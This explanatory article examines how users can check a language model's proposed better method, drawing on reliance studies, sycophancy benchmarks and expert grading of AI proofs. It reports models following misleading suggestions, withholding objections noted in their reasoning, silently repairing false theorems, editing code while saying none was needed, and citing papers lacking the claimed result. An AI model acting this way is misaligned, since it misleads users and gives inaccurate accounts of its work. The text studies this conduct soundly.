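# When users can check a language model's better method instead of taking its word, in coding and reasoning

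## What it means to check a proposal rather than defer to it

Many people use language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to text, to write code, do calculations and work through arguments. They often already have a method in mind, such as a loop they want to finish or a proof step they want to repair. Sometimes the model proposes a different method as better. The user can then test whether it is better or take the model's word for it.

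Suppose a user wants the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and is adding them one by one: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10. The model instead suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For n = 100, this is 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050. The formula is correct, but a user who has never seen it can't know that yet.

A proposal is a model's suggestion that the user should use a different method from the one they asked for or were using. Users defer when they accept a proposal because the model made it, without checking it themselves. An independent check is a test of the proposal whose result does not depend on the model being right. Ground truth is the correct answer, known from a source other than the user or the model. For the sum, that source could be a textbook.

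### The four outcomes

A proposal can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | The user gains a better method | Under-reliance: the user keeps the worse method |
| Model wrong | Over-reliance: the user takes on a worse method | The user rightly keeps the old method |

Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Because both are actions, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates over-reliance from trust. It gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a model despite knowing enough to act differently. Such a programmer may not trust the model much and may accept the code just to save time.

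A user can also agree with a model without relying on it, for example if they had already worked out the formula themselves. To distinguish agreement from reliance, some researchers record what people decide before they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where a person starts with the right decision, receives wrong advice and switches. This kind of measurement suits proposals about methods, because the user's original method is a record of what they chose before seeing the proposal.

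The two errors are rarely equally harmful. If the user wrongly rejects the formula, they go on adding and reach 5,050 a few minutes later. If they accept a wrong formula, they get a wrong total and may never find out. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument about community health workers: a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. The argument depends on the fallback being sound. A programmer whose existing method has a serious bug is much worse off for rejecting the repair.

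In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice in 75% of trials. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. By subtraction, they accepted correct advice in 54.2% and wrong advice in 15.3%. They therefore accepted about three-fifths of the wrong advice and rejected more than a quarter of the correct advice. The researchers also varied how the interface presented the advice. Between two of the versions, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Participants had become more willing to accept advice without getting better at judging whether it was correct.

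*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. A person who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well without having that ability. The table above has the same limitation. It records only the outcome, so a user who deferred to a correct proposal is counted in the same cell as one who checked it carefully.

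### Three claims inside "better"

The table also treats a proposal as simply right or wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* that most studies of reliance make this assumption, and that it fits generative systems badly because their output can be partly correct. For example, "My method is better" contains three claims that each need a separate check: that the method gives correct results, that it solves the user's problem, and that it beats the user's own method on some stated measure, such as time or simplicity.

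The formula for the sum is correct if it gives the same total as adding the numbers one at a time, and that doesn't depend on the user's circumstances.

The formula for adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 can be correct and still not solve the user's problem. Suppose the numbers are amounts on a hundred invoices, from £1 to £100, and the customer has cancelled two of them. The formula correctly gives 5,050 for the full run, but that is the wrong total for the remaining invoices. Or suppose the user is a student whose teacher set the sum as practice in writing loops. Checking the algebra would not expose either mismatch. The user has to compare the method's assumptions (that the numbers are an unbroken run of whole numbers starting at 1, and that only the total is wanted) with facts that the model may never have received.

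Before testing whether the formula is better than the old method, the user has to choose a measure. Adding the numbers by hand takes 99 additions, while the formula takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving, so the formula is clearly less work by hand. On a computer, both methods finish too quickly for the user to notice a difference, so a claim that the formula is faster would be true but useless. If the user mainly needs a method that still works when the amounts change, the old method may well be better, because adding works for any list of amounts and the formula does not.

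A demonstration that a method works is therefore no evidence that it works better than the alternatives. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that looks at a maze with three exits, recommends the one with the shortest route, and draws a path to it. The drawing lets a person confirm that the path reaches the exit, but barely helps them decide whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit before the explanation helped them. Likewise, the user has to count the steps of both methods for the sum.

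### What trying n = 4 establishes

The quickest way to check that the formula is correct is to try it on a case small enough to do by hand. For n = 4, addition gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and the formula gives 4 × 5 / 2 = 10. This check is fully independent because the user did the additions, and a wrong formula could have given a different number.

This check also catches the likely mistakes. If the model had produced n(n − 1)/2, the result would have been 6, and n²/2 would have given 8.

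The test doesn't check any other value of n, including the 100 that the user asked about. The expression 3n − 2 also gives 10 when n = 4, but for n = 100 it gives 298. Testing more small cases helps, but it always leaves other values unchecked. For example, adding (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) to the correct formula changes nothing at n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the altered formula passes all four tests. At n = 5 it gives 39 instead of 15, and at n = 100 it is wrong by more than 90 million. Nobody would propose such a formula for this sum, but a computer program with an untested special case behaves in much the same way.

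One way to check the formula is to do the whole sum by hand. That shows whether the formula is right for n = 100, but it takes all the work the formula was meant to save. The other way is a proof by induction, which establishes a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first one and then showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

The first case is n = 1. The sum is 1, and the formula gives 1 × 2 / 2 = 1.

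Now suppose the formula is right for some number k, so that 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2. The next sum has one more term, k + 1, so it equals k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1). Factoring out k + 1 gives (k + 1)(k/2 + 1), which equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. That is the original formula with k + 1 in place of k. So if the formula holds for 1, it holds for 2, and if it holds for 2, it holds for 3, and so on through 100 and beyond.

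The false formulas fail at the step from k to k + 1, where the true sum grows by k + 1 but 3n − 2 always grows by 3. A user who works through each line can accept a proof from the model, because the result then depends on the algebra rather than on the model. The user needs to know enough algebra to notice a bad line.

Models themselves sometimes treat a single case as proof of a general claim. *Hard2Verify* is a set of difficult mathematics problems with solutions by language models, in which human annotators marked every step as right or wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, on one problem of International Mathematical Olympiad standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators caught the gap, but a second model checking the solution passed the step without mentioning it.

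### Why rereading and asking again fall short

Rereading a model's answer is a check if the user redoes the algebra along the way. A user who only considers whether the explanation still sounds convincing has no evidence beyond the text whose truth is in question, and a wrong explanation can read as smoothly as a right one. Passi and colleagues cite research showing that users often take an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy.

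To interpret a model's reply to "Are you sure?", a user needs to know how that model behaves on questions with known answers. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested this challenge on four models with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. GPT-5.2 went from 133 right answers to 67, abandoning 72 right answers and correcting 6 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro corrected 7 and abandoned 2, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 10 and abandoned 9. A changed answer therefore suggested that the original was wrong for Gemini 3 Pro and right for GPT-5.2, but suggested little either way for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may abandon fewer right answers, but users would still need to know how each model behaves.

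When a model repeats an answer, that is weak evidence that the answer is correct. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 short factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still got wrong after a user had asked it to answer again. Asking more times corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Giving the model the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording, but plausible wrong answers from the user also turned many right answers into wrong ones. Users who don't already know the correct answer therefore learn very little by asking again.

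Arguing with a model is not a reliable way to check its proposal, because the user may talk it out of a correct one. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by giving them a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. GPT-5.1, with its reasoning mode switched off, gave up the right answer in 23.4% of cases, and the rates across all seven models ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%.

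The common weakness is that the cause of the first error can also affect the second opinion. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had small open models answer questions about medical images, then retry the ones they got wrong without seeing their earlier answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Images are a harder test than sums, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that mathematical and logical tasks gain more than others from having a model check the work. Even so, across their nine sets of problems, the gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers. The hand calculation for n = 4 avoids this problem because the model's errors can't affect the user's additions.

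### When deference is reasonable

Deference can still be sensible, and people defer to pharmacists and railway timetables every day. Fok and Weld prefer to judge a person's strategy rather than the outcome of each decision, because a sensible decision to defer can turn out badly. In their view, a person relies appropriately by accepting advice when the adviser can be expected to do better than they would. They imagine a task on which the person is right 60% of the time and the AI system 99.999% of the time. An unsure person should accept the system's answer, and that decision is still a good one on the rare occasion when the answer is wrong.

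A person who always defers to an adviser can't be more accurate than the adviser. Fok and Weld also describe an AI system that is right only 10% of the time, on a task where people can tell perfectly whether each answer is correct. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would do much worse by deferring to this system. But if they accept its correct answers and solve the rest without help, their accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. A good check can make even a poor adviser useful, though the gain here is only two percentage points.

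Philosophers call the case for deferring to a better performer the track-record argument. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts part of it. He thinks users should by default defer to a system with a demonstrated advantage. But they should hold back if the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have reasons the system probably did not consider, such as the two cancelled invoices. Lange also thinks few current AI systems easily meet the standard for default deference, which includes sustained accuracy in a domain and some way for users to notice failures.

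Such a record exists only because someone compared past answers with ground truth, so deference relies on checks that the user or other people made earlier. Whether to check also depends on how much harm an error would do compared with the effort of checking. For a pub quiz, a user could reasonably take 5,050 on the model's word. If the formula is about to go into billing software that will run it on every customer's account, the user has good reason to spend two minutes checking n = 4 and the induction. The user should also confirm that the invoice amounts run from 1 without a gap, because even a long record of correct formulas is no evidence about the invoices.

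## When a model tells the user that another method is better

A user can check a proposal only if the model makes one. Suppose the user with the hundred invoices has learned the formula n(n + 1)/2 and asks a model to put it into a billing program. The model can read the invoice file, which lists two of the invoices as cancelled. It has to notice that the formula no longer fits and tell the user before the program sends any bills.

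The model can fail at each of these steps. It may never compare the formula with the file. It may notice the mismatch while reasoning but write the formula anyway because the user asked for it. It may mention the problem only in a closing note, after customers have received the wrong bills. Or, without telling the user, it may write a loop that skips the cancelled invoices, which gives correct totals but leaves the user believing the formula works.

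### Why models go along with a flawed method

Programmers call one cause the XY problem, in which a person asks for help with an attempted solution, X, when the underlying problem needs a different one, Y. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks how to install a louder car stereo when the real trouble is a rattling engine. A good answer about stereos would not fix the engine. The driver thinks the decision is already made and may not mention the engine, so a helper has to infer the real problem from whatever clues there are.

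Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, can cause the same failure even when the model has all the facts. It comes partly from training models to produce answers that people rate highly, since people often like being agreed with. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

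### Misleading suggestions in six benchmarks

Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often models follow bad advice, using tasks from six existing benchmarks. Each task has an instruction, an environment (such as a folder of code), and an oracle, which is any means of checking whether an output is correct (such as a test suite). The researchers added a wrong suggestion to the instruction and changed nothing else.

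For five of the benchmarks, a language model wrote the suggestions after seeing the correct answer. It had to find a plausible idea that would lead to failure and state it confidently, starting with "I think". For a bug in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, the model wrote that the problem was a login form not cleaning up usernames and that the code that validates them worked properly. The suggestion was only an opinion, so a model that received it could ignore it and still solve the original task.

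Two of these five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, contain real software problems. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, MCP-Atlas has research tasks that need outside tools, and Humanity's Last Exam has difficult academic questions. The sixth benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a second model playing the customer. The researchers wrote the suggestions for this benchmark themselves. For example, a customer might claim that upgrading to business class would solve an unrelated problem.

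Wu and colleagues define the XY drop as the relative change in a model's score:

XY drop = (score with the suggestion − original score) / original score

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.4% on Terminal-Bench (60 of 89 tasks) without the misleading suggestions and 36.0% (32 tasks) with them. This relative drop of 46.7% was the largest for any model on a whole benchmark. The table gives each model's percentage score without and with the suggestions.

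| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 | 88.8 → 65.8 | 85.6 → 53.8 | 91.4 → 67.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90.0 → 75.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 77.2 → 68.8 | 78.0 → 70.8 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 71.0 → 59.5 | 57.5 → 48.0 | 53.8 → 37.2 | 53.8 → 42.8 | 61.5 → 63.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 68.5 → 44.9 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
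| Humanity's Last Exam | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 | 46.8 → 41.5 | 43.6 → 38.5 | 51.8 → 48.5 |
| MCP-Atlas | 80.0 → 75.2 | 77.8 → 61.8 | 79.6 → 58.8 | 83.0 → 68.1 | 66.9 → 55.0 |

Scores fell in 29 of the 30 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest relative drop on three of the six benchmarks, but on SWE-bench Verified it fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, a larger relative drop than any Gemini model had. Comparisons between developers are rough. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model was given suggestions it had written, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were given suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

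When given a suggestion, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 25.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks it had solved without one, but its overall score fell by only 9.1%. It must also have solved a fair number of tasks it had failed without one, so its results probably vary by chance from run to run. The overall drop is the safer figure because it counts changes in both directions.

Being able to run tests partly protected the models. When Wu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to follow the user's suggestions exactly, it still solved 50.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 60.6%. The researchers attribute this to the models running tests and correcting themselves. But the test suite scores only the code, so a model that silently drops the user's idea gets the same score as one that explains why the idea was wrong.

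Because the researchers built the suggestions to mislead, the results don't show how often real users are wrong. Ignoring every suggestion would not have hurt a model's results here, but ignoring real users would be a poor policy. Of the 500 original bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, 298 contained the reporter's idea about the cause or the fix, and some of those ideas were presumably good. Wu and colleagues removed all of these ideas before adding the misleading ones.

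### Objections that stay in the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the user may see little or none of it. Wu and colleagues compared this reasoning with what the models told customers on τ²-bench, using another model to label the conversations. On average, the models identified the flaw in the customer's request, or the company rule against it, in their reasoning in 92.1% of the traces (the full records of what a model wrote and did).

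Gemini 3.1 Pro did not tell the customer about the problem in 23.0% of the cases where its reasoning had identified it, compared with 30.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 33.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In those cases, the customer had no objection to check. A model assigned the labels, so some will be wrong, and written reasoning may be an incomplete guide to how a model arrives at its reply.

Across the benchmarks, models that went along with a suggestion had more often failed to examine it than complied despite doubts. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the suggestion as fact in 53.5% of the cases where it explicitly accepted a misleading one, and GPT-5.5 did so in 89.3% of its cases. Claude Opus 4.8 expressed doubts but complied anyway in 19.0% of its cases, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5.5. In failed attempts, models usually accepted the suggestion early.

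Models also sometimes presented the user's mistake as their own. In the Django task, Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote that it had "initially" thought the problem was in the login form, although the idea came from the user. A user who reads this may not realise that their own diagnosis was wrong.

### Insistent users and standing warnings

In the standard τ²-bench test, the simulated customer gives up the suggestion as soon as the model objects to it. Wu and colleagues also tested three Gemini models in three industries with a more stubborn customer, who gives in only after a full explanation. The drop was larger with this customer in seven of the nine comparisons, the same in one and smaller in one.

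The additional losses were small. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the airline tasks, the drop grew from 47.6% to 52.4%, a difference of two tasks out of 50. Most of the loss already occurred with customers who would have accepted a simple no.

One of the stubborn customers wanted to change some T-shirts in an order to purple, then said that cancelling the order would solve everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro cancelled it and arranged a refund of $2,772.44. It asked the customer to confirm the cancellation, but not whether they still wanted purple T-shirts. A real customer might have changed their mind about the T-shirts, and the model could have found out by asking.

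The researchers added a general warning to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In it, they described the XY problem and told the model to evaluate suggestions critically, which helped unevenly. On Terminal-Bench, the warning cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 46.7% to 18.3% and removed Gemini 3.7 Flash's drop. On τ²-bench, the three Gemini models still lost between 7.3% and 20.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the warning did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 10.9% without it and 11.1% with it.

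A more specific warning quoted the misleading suggestion and told the model to ignore it. With this warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost at most 3.3% on any of the four benchmarks. Only someone who already knows the user is wrong could write such a warning, so it is mainly useful for confirming that the suggestions caused the losses. To help the models deal with stubborn customers, Wu and colleagues told them to expect insistence and to explain politely why the request wouldn't help. Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss on the airline tasks then shrank from 53.3% to 15.6%, which suggests that it could often handle these conversations but didn't by default.

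### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether a model will correct a user, because a mathematical statement is either true or false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) used a model to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the results, leaving 504 problems. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with six given corners. The altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is false.

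The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if the model produced a supposed proof of the false statement. GPT-5 did so for 29.0% of the problems, the lowest rate among ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2%. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much stronger at mathematics.

Greater skill would probably help, but it would not be enough. On problems that required a full proof, GPT-5 tried to prove 47.7% of the user's false statements when it could not solve the original problem. When it could solve the original, and so had the ability to find the error, it still tried to prove 21.5% of the false statements.

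Petrov and colleagues also separated models that pointed out the error from models that quietly repaired the theorem and proved the repaired version. They consider pointing out the error more appropriate. When they told the models to check each statement before trying to prove it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of sycophantic answers fell by 34.1 percentage points, but the gains from this instruction came mainly from silent repairs. A user who receives a silent repair may have a valid proof of a different theorem, and has to compare the two statements word by word to notice the change.

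### How a missing objection affects novices

Bo and colleagues tested what happens when a model doesn't object to a user's mistaken ideas. They asked 24 university students to debug two small machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors, and gave them 10 to 15 minutes per program. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that agreed with their mistaken ideas, and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them.

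With the corrective chatbot, students closed 49.3% of the gap in prediction quality between the faulty program and a fully repaired one, compared with 4.8% with the agreeable chatbot, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely with both. Students brought misconceptions to each chatbot about equally often and relied on each to a similar extent, but they spent far more of their time acting on bad advice with the agreeable one.

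Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which another model that had seen the solutions prepared. The researchers told the agreeable chatbot to be sycophantic. Ordinary assistants have neither the list nor the instruction, so the gap between two of them would probably be smaller.

Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other, and on average the students rated the two as about equally helpful and reliable. One student who did worse with the agreeable chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. Users have difficulty noticing that an objection is missing when they don't know enough to raise it themselves.

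An objection doesn't always work either. One student believed that a program couldn't be overfitting (learning accidental details of its training data) because it used only six features. The student ignored the corrective chatbot's objection to this and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed. The student under-relied on the chatbot, weighing its opinion against their own without running a test. Comparing the program's score on its training data with its score on new data would have given them evidence that didn't depend on the chatbot.

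### Editing code that needs no more edits

Sometimes the best proposal is to do nothing. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested this with refactoring, rewriting code to be clearer or simpler without changing what it does. They gave five models 60 small Java projects that were already in good condition. A simulated user then asked for refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why.

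Standard measures of code quality improved mainly in the first round and then levelled off, but the models left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 rounds. On the 50 shorter projects, GPT-5.4 changed the most lines, about 31 times as many as the original code contained. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on those projects, after about three rounds on average, but often resumed when the user asked again.

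Repeating a request ten times is a fairly clear sign that the user wants more changes, so the models' compliance is easier to defend here than in the billing example. Jiang and colleagues call their simulated user a worst case. They did not check whether the edited code still worked, but they argue that every unnecessary edit takes people time to review and maintain. In 275 of the 454 rounds without an edit, the model asked for a concrete goal, which a real user could supply in one sentence.

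The researchers also report that models edited code while saying that no change was needed. Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of the rounds in which it made such a statement on the ten larger projects. This figure may include rounds without a contradiction, because the researchers found the statements by searching for key phrases. A model that makes an edit and then reports that nothing further is needed could match the same search. Of all the rounds the search found, 28% contained an edit. The researchers count these rounds as errors when they assess the search, but as contradictions when they assess the models.

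### Objecting and leaving the choice to the user

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions, and that it does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Anthropic also wants Claude to speak frankly and to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. In the billing example, this would mean telling the user about the cancelled invoices and then letting them choose.

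The document generally favours judgement over fixed rules. Anthropic acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as intended, and Claude Opus 4.8's losses on XYEval are consistent with this.

The choice should stay with the user mainly because they may know something the model does not. A programmer may need an awkward method because an old system accepts nothing else. The user also has to live with the result, and the model's objection may be wrong. The argument is weaker when the user can't judge the objection, as with the student who misunderstood overfitting. But a model that overruled such users would also do so when it was mistaken, and they would be the least able to notice. It is better for the model to give them a fact they can look up, such as the numbers of the two cancelled invoices.

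The user also has to spend time reading each objection, thinking about it and perhaps testing it. Suppose that takes two minutes, and correcting a wrong set of bills would take five hours. The objection is then worth raising if it has more than a 1 in 150 chance of being correct. If the better method would save only three minutes, the chance has to be more than 2 in 3. Both figures assume that the user's check reliably separates good objections from bad ones. A model that is often wrong about small improvements should therefore leave most of them out, especially since a user who has read many pointless objections may skip later ones.

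When the model should raise an objection depends on how easily the user can undo the action. If nobody has run the code yet, the model can deliver its own version and state at the top what it changed. A refund or a batch of bills is much harder to take back, so the model has to object before acting.

A silent change of method avoids interrupting the user, but it takes away their chance to check. Suppose the model, without saying so, replaces the formula with a loop that skips the cancelled invoices. The user may test the formula with n = 4 and get the right answer, even though the formula is no longer in the program. They may also keep using the formula for other customers who have cancelled invoices. If this company charges a fee for cancellations, the loop is wrong too, which the user could have pointed out immediately if the model had mentioned the change.

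## How often the proposed method is right

When a model objects to a user's method, the user has to judge how likely the objection is to be correct. The tests with misleading suggestions and false theorems can't be used to estimate this, because the user in them was always wrong, while real users are often right.

When a model contradicts a user, the user needs to know how accurate the model is on questions where the two disagree. That accuracy can be far lower than the model's average, such as its score on a set of exam questions, because the average also includes questions on which they would agree.

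### The odds after a disagreement

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as which of two programs runs faster. Let m be the probability that the model is right and u the probability that the user is right. Assume their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other.

With only two answers, the model and the user disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. The model is right and the user wrong with probability m(1 − u). The user is right and the model wrong with probability u(1 − m). The chance that the model is right, once they have disagreed, is its share of the total:

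P(model right given disagreement) = m(1 − u) / [m(1 − u) + u(1 − m)]

For a model that is right 90% of the time and a user who is right 80% of the time, this gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If the user is right 95% of the time, it gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions when m = 0.9.

| User's accuracy | Disagreements | Model right | User right | Chance that the model is right |
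|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 80% | 260 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 90% | 180 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 95% | 140 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 99% | 108 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. It agrees with the user who is right 80% of the time on 740 questions, and it is right on 720 of those, or 97%. The model makes 100 errors in total, and 80 of them are among the 260 questions where it and the user disagree.

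The same calculation is quicker with odds. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and a user with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 that the model is right. The user with 95% accuracy has odds of 19 to 1, so the odds that the model is right in a disagreement fall to 9 to 19.

A user's accuracy, u, depends on the question. The person with the hundred invoices might be right 80% of the time about algebra and 95% of the time about which customers have cancelled. They should then give more weight to the model's objection to a formula than to its objection to their list of cancellations, even if the model is equally accurate on both. The calculation also requires an accurate estimate of u. Someone who is right 80% of the time but believes they are right 95% of the time will expect the model to be wrong in most disagreements, when it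 is right in more than two-thirds of them.

### More than two answers, and shared errors

Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the model and the user can disagree and both be wrong. If they never give the same wrong answer, a model with 90% accuracy and a user with 80% accuracy disagree on 280 questions in 1,000. The model is right on 64% of these, the user on 29% and neither on 7%.

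On hard questions, the model and the user can both be wrong in the largest share of their disagreements. If the model is right 40% of the time and the user 30%, they disagree on 880 of 1,000 questions, and both are wrong on 420 of those. Rejecting the model's method therefore doesn't give the user a reason to keep the old one.

Errors can also overlap, perhaps because the user and the model relied on the same mistaken tutorial, or because the question is hard for everyone. On the two-answer question with accuracies of 90% and 80%, both would be wrong on 20 questions in 1,000 if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 50, the user is wrong alone on 150 and the model is wrong alone on 50, so the model is right in 75% of disagreements rather than 69%. For the 95% user, an overlap of 30 questions cuts the model's share from 32% to 22%. Shared errors therefore increase the share of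 disagreements in which the more accurate of the two is right. They also lower the chance that an agreed answer is right, from 97% to 94% for the 80% user.

The formula also assumes that the user and the model answer separately, but a model usually sees the user's method before it replies. If the model objects only when the evidence is strong, its objections will be right more often than the formula predicts. If the user asks for improvements, the model may propose one even when none is worth making, as models often did in the refactoring experiment.

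### Proofs graded by experts

To use the formula, a user needs a value of m for their kind of question. Some of the most careful measurements come from mathematics, though mostly on very hard problems. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten problems in *First Proof* in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for a short time.

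The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI used a model still in training and thought at least six of its answers were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* discloses that, for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. A user who receives one reply doesn't benefit from this selection.

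*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) was stricter than the first batch. The researchers ran four systems themselves and gave them no human help after entering the problems. Thirty mathematicians then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, with at least two referees for each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees could pass a proof with a mathematical error if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction, so a pass doesn't guarantee that the proof was correct as delivered.

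Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems, but no single system passed on all seven (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*). *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes one of the four, a program that calls several models many times and checks their work. It reports that this program passed on six problems, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro passed on four of the nine problems in the comparison. A mathematician who put one of those nine problems to GPT-5.5 Pro would have had a less than even chance of getting a proof that passed.

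The referees repeatedly found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" without giving any, or cited a paper that didn't contain the result. A reader who checked a few steps at random could easily have found them all correct.

Newer models do better. In October, First Proof (2026) reported that a single query to GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and ProofCouncil solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download and run, solved none, with major errors in every submission. Running the ten problems cost $1,888 with ProofCouncil and $36 with GPT-6 Astra. Someone who asks a model once should expect a success rate closer to GPT-6 Astra's.

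The October test penalised wrong answers more than blank ones. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the two remaining systems scored four and three, and that one system declined five problems. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) identifies the system with missing answers as Anthropic's Siege. Siege submitted only five proofs, so it could have scored at most five out of ten. The score out of ten measures how much help the system gives, but a user with one of its proofs would want the success rate among the five it submitted.

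These samples are small. Seven successes on ten randomly drawn problems would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and these ten were not randomly drawn. Before the June test, the organisers tried candidate problems on several models and dropped two that followed quickly from published work. None of those models solved any of the remaining ten, so an ordinary research question is probably easier for a model than these were. Jiang, Liang and colleagues also advise against pooling the batches, which differ in problems and rules.

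Suppose the model is nevertheless right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and a specialist who is right 95% of the time disagrees with it. By the formula, the model has only an 11% chance of being right. But a specialist's first opinion may be much less reliable than 95%. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed one of the June problems, said he and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove that a family of spaces had a property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

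### Problems solved and proofs offered

Some studies report the share of attempted problems that a system solved, which can be very different from the share of its proposed solutions that were right.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, statements he thought might be true but could not prove. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, 2026) describes an attempt to work through such problems with Google's model. According to Jiang, Liang and colleagues, the project screened 700 conjectures and settled 13. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and eight were already in the literature.

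The model settled 13 of the 700 conjectures, or less than 2%, but its proposed solutions may have been right more often than that. A system that offered 13 proofs, all correct, would have settled as many conjectures as one that offered 600 proofs, of which 13 were correct, but a user would have much less reason to trust a proof from the second system. To work out the error rate, the user needs to know how many solutions the model proposed and how many of them experts rejected.

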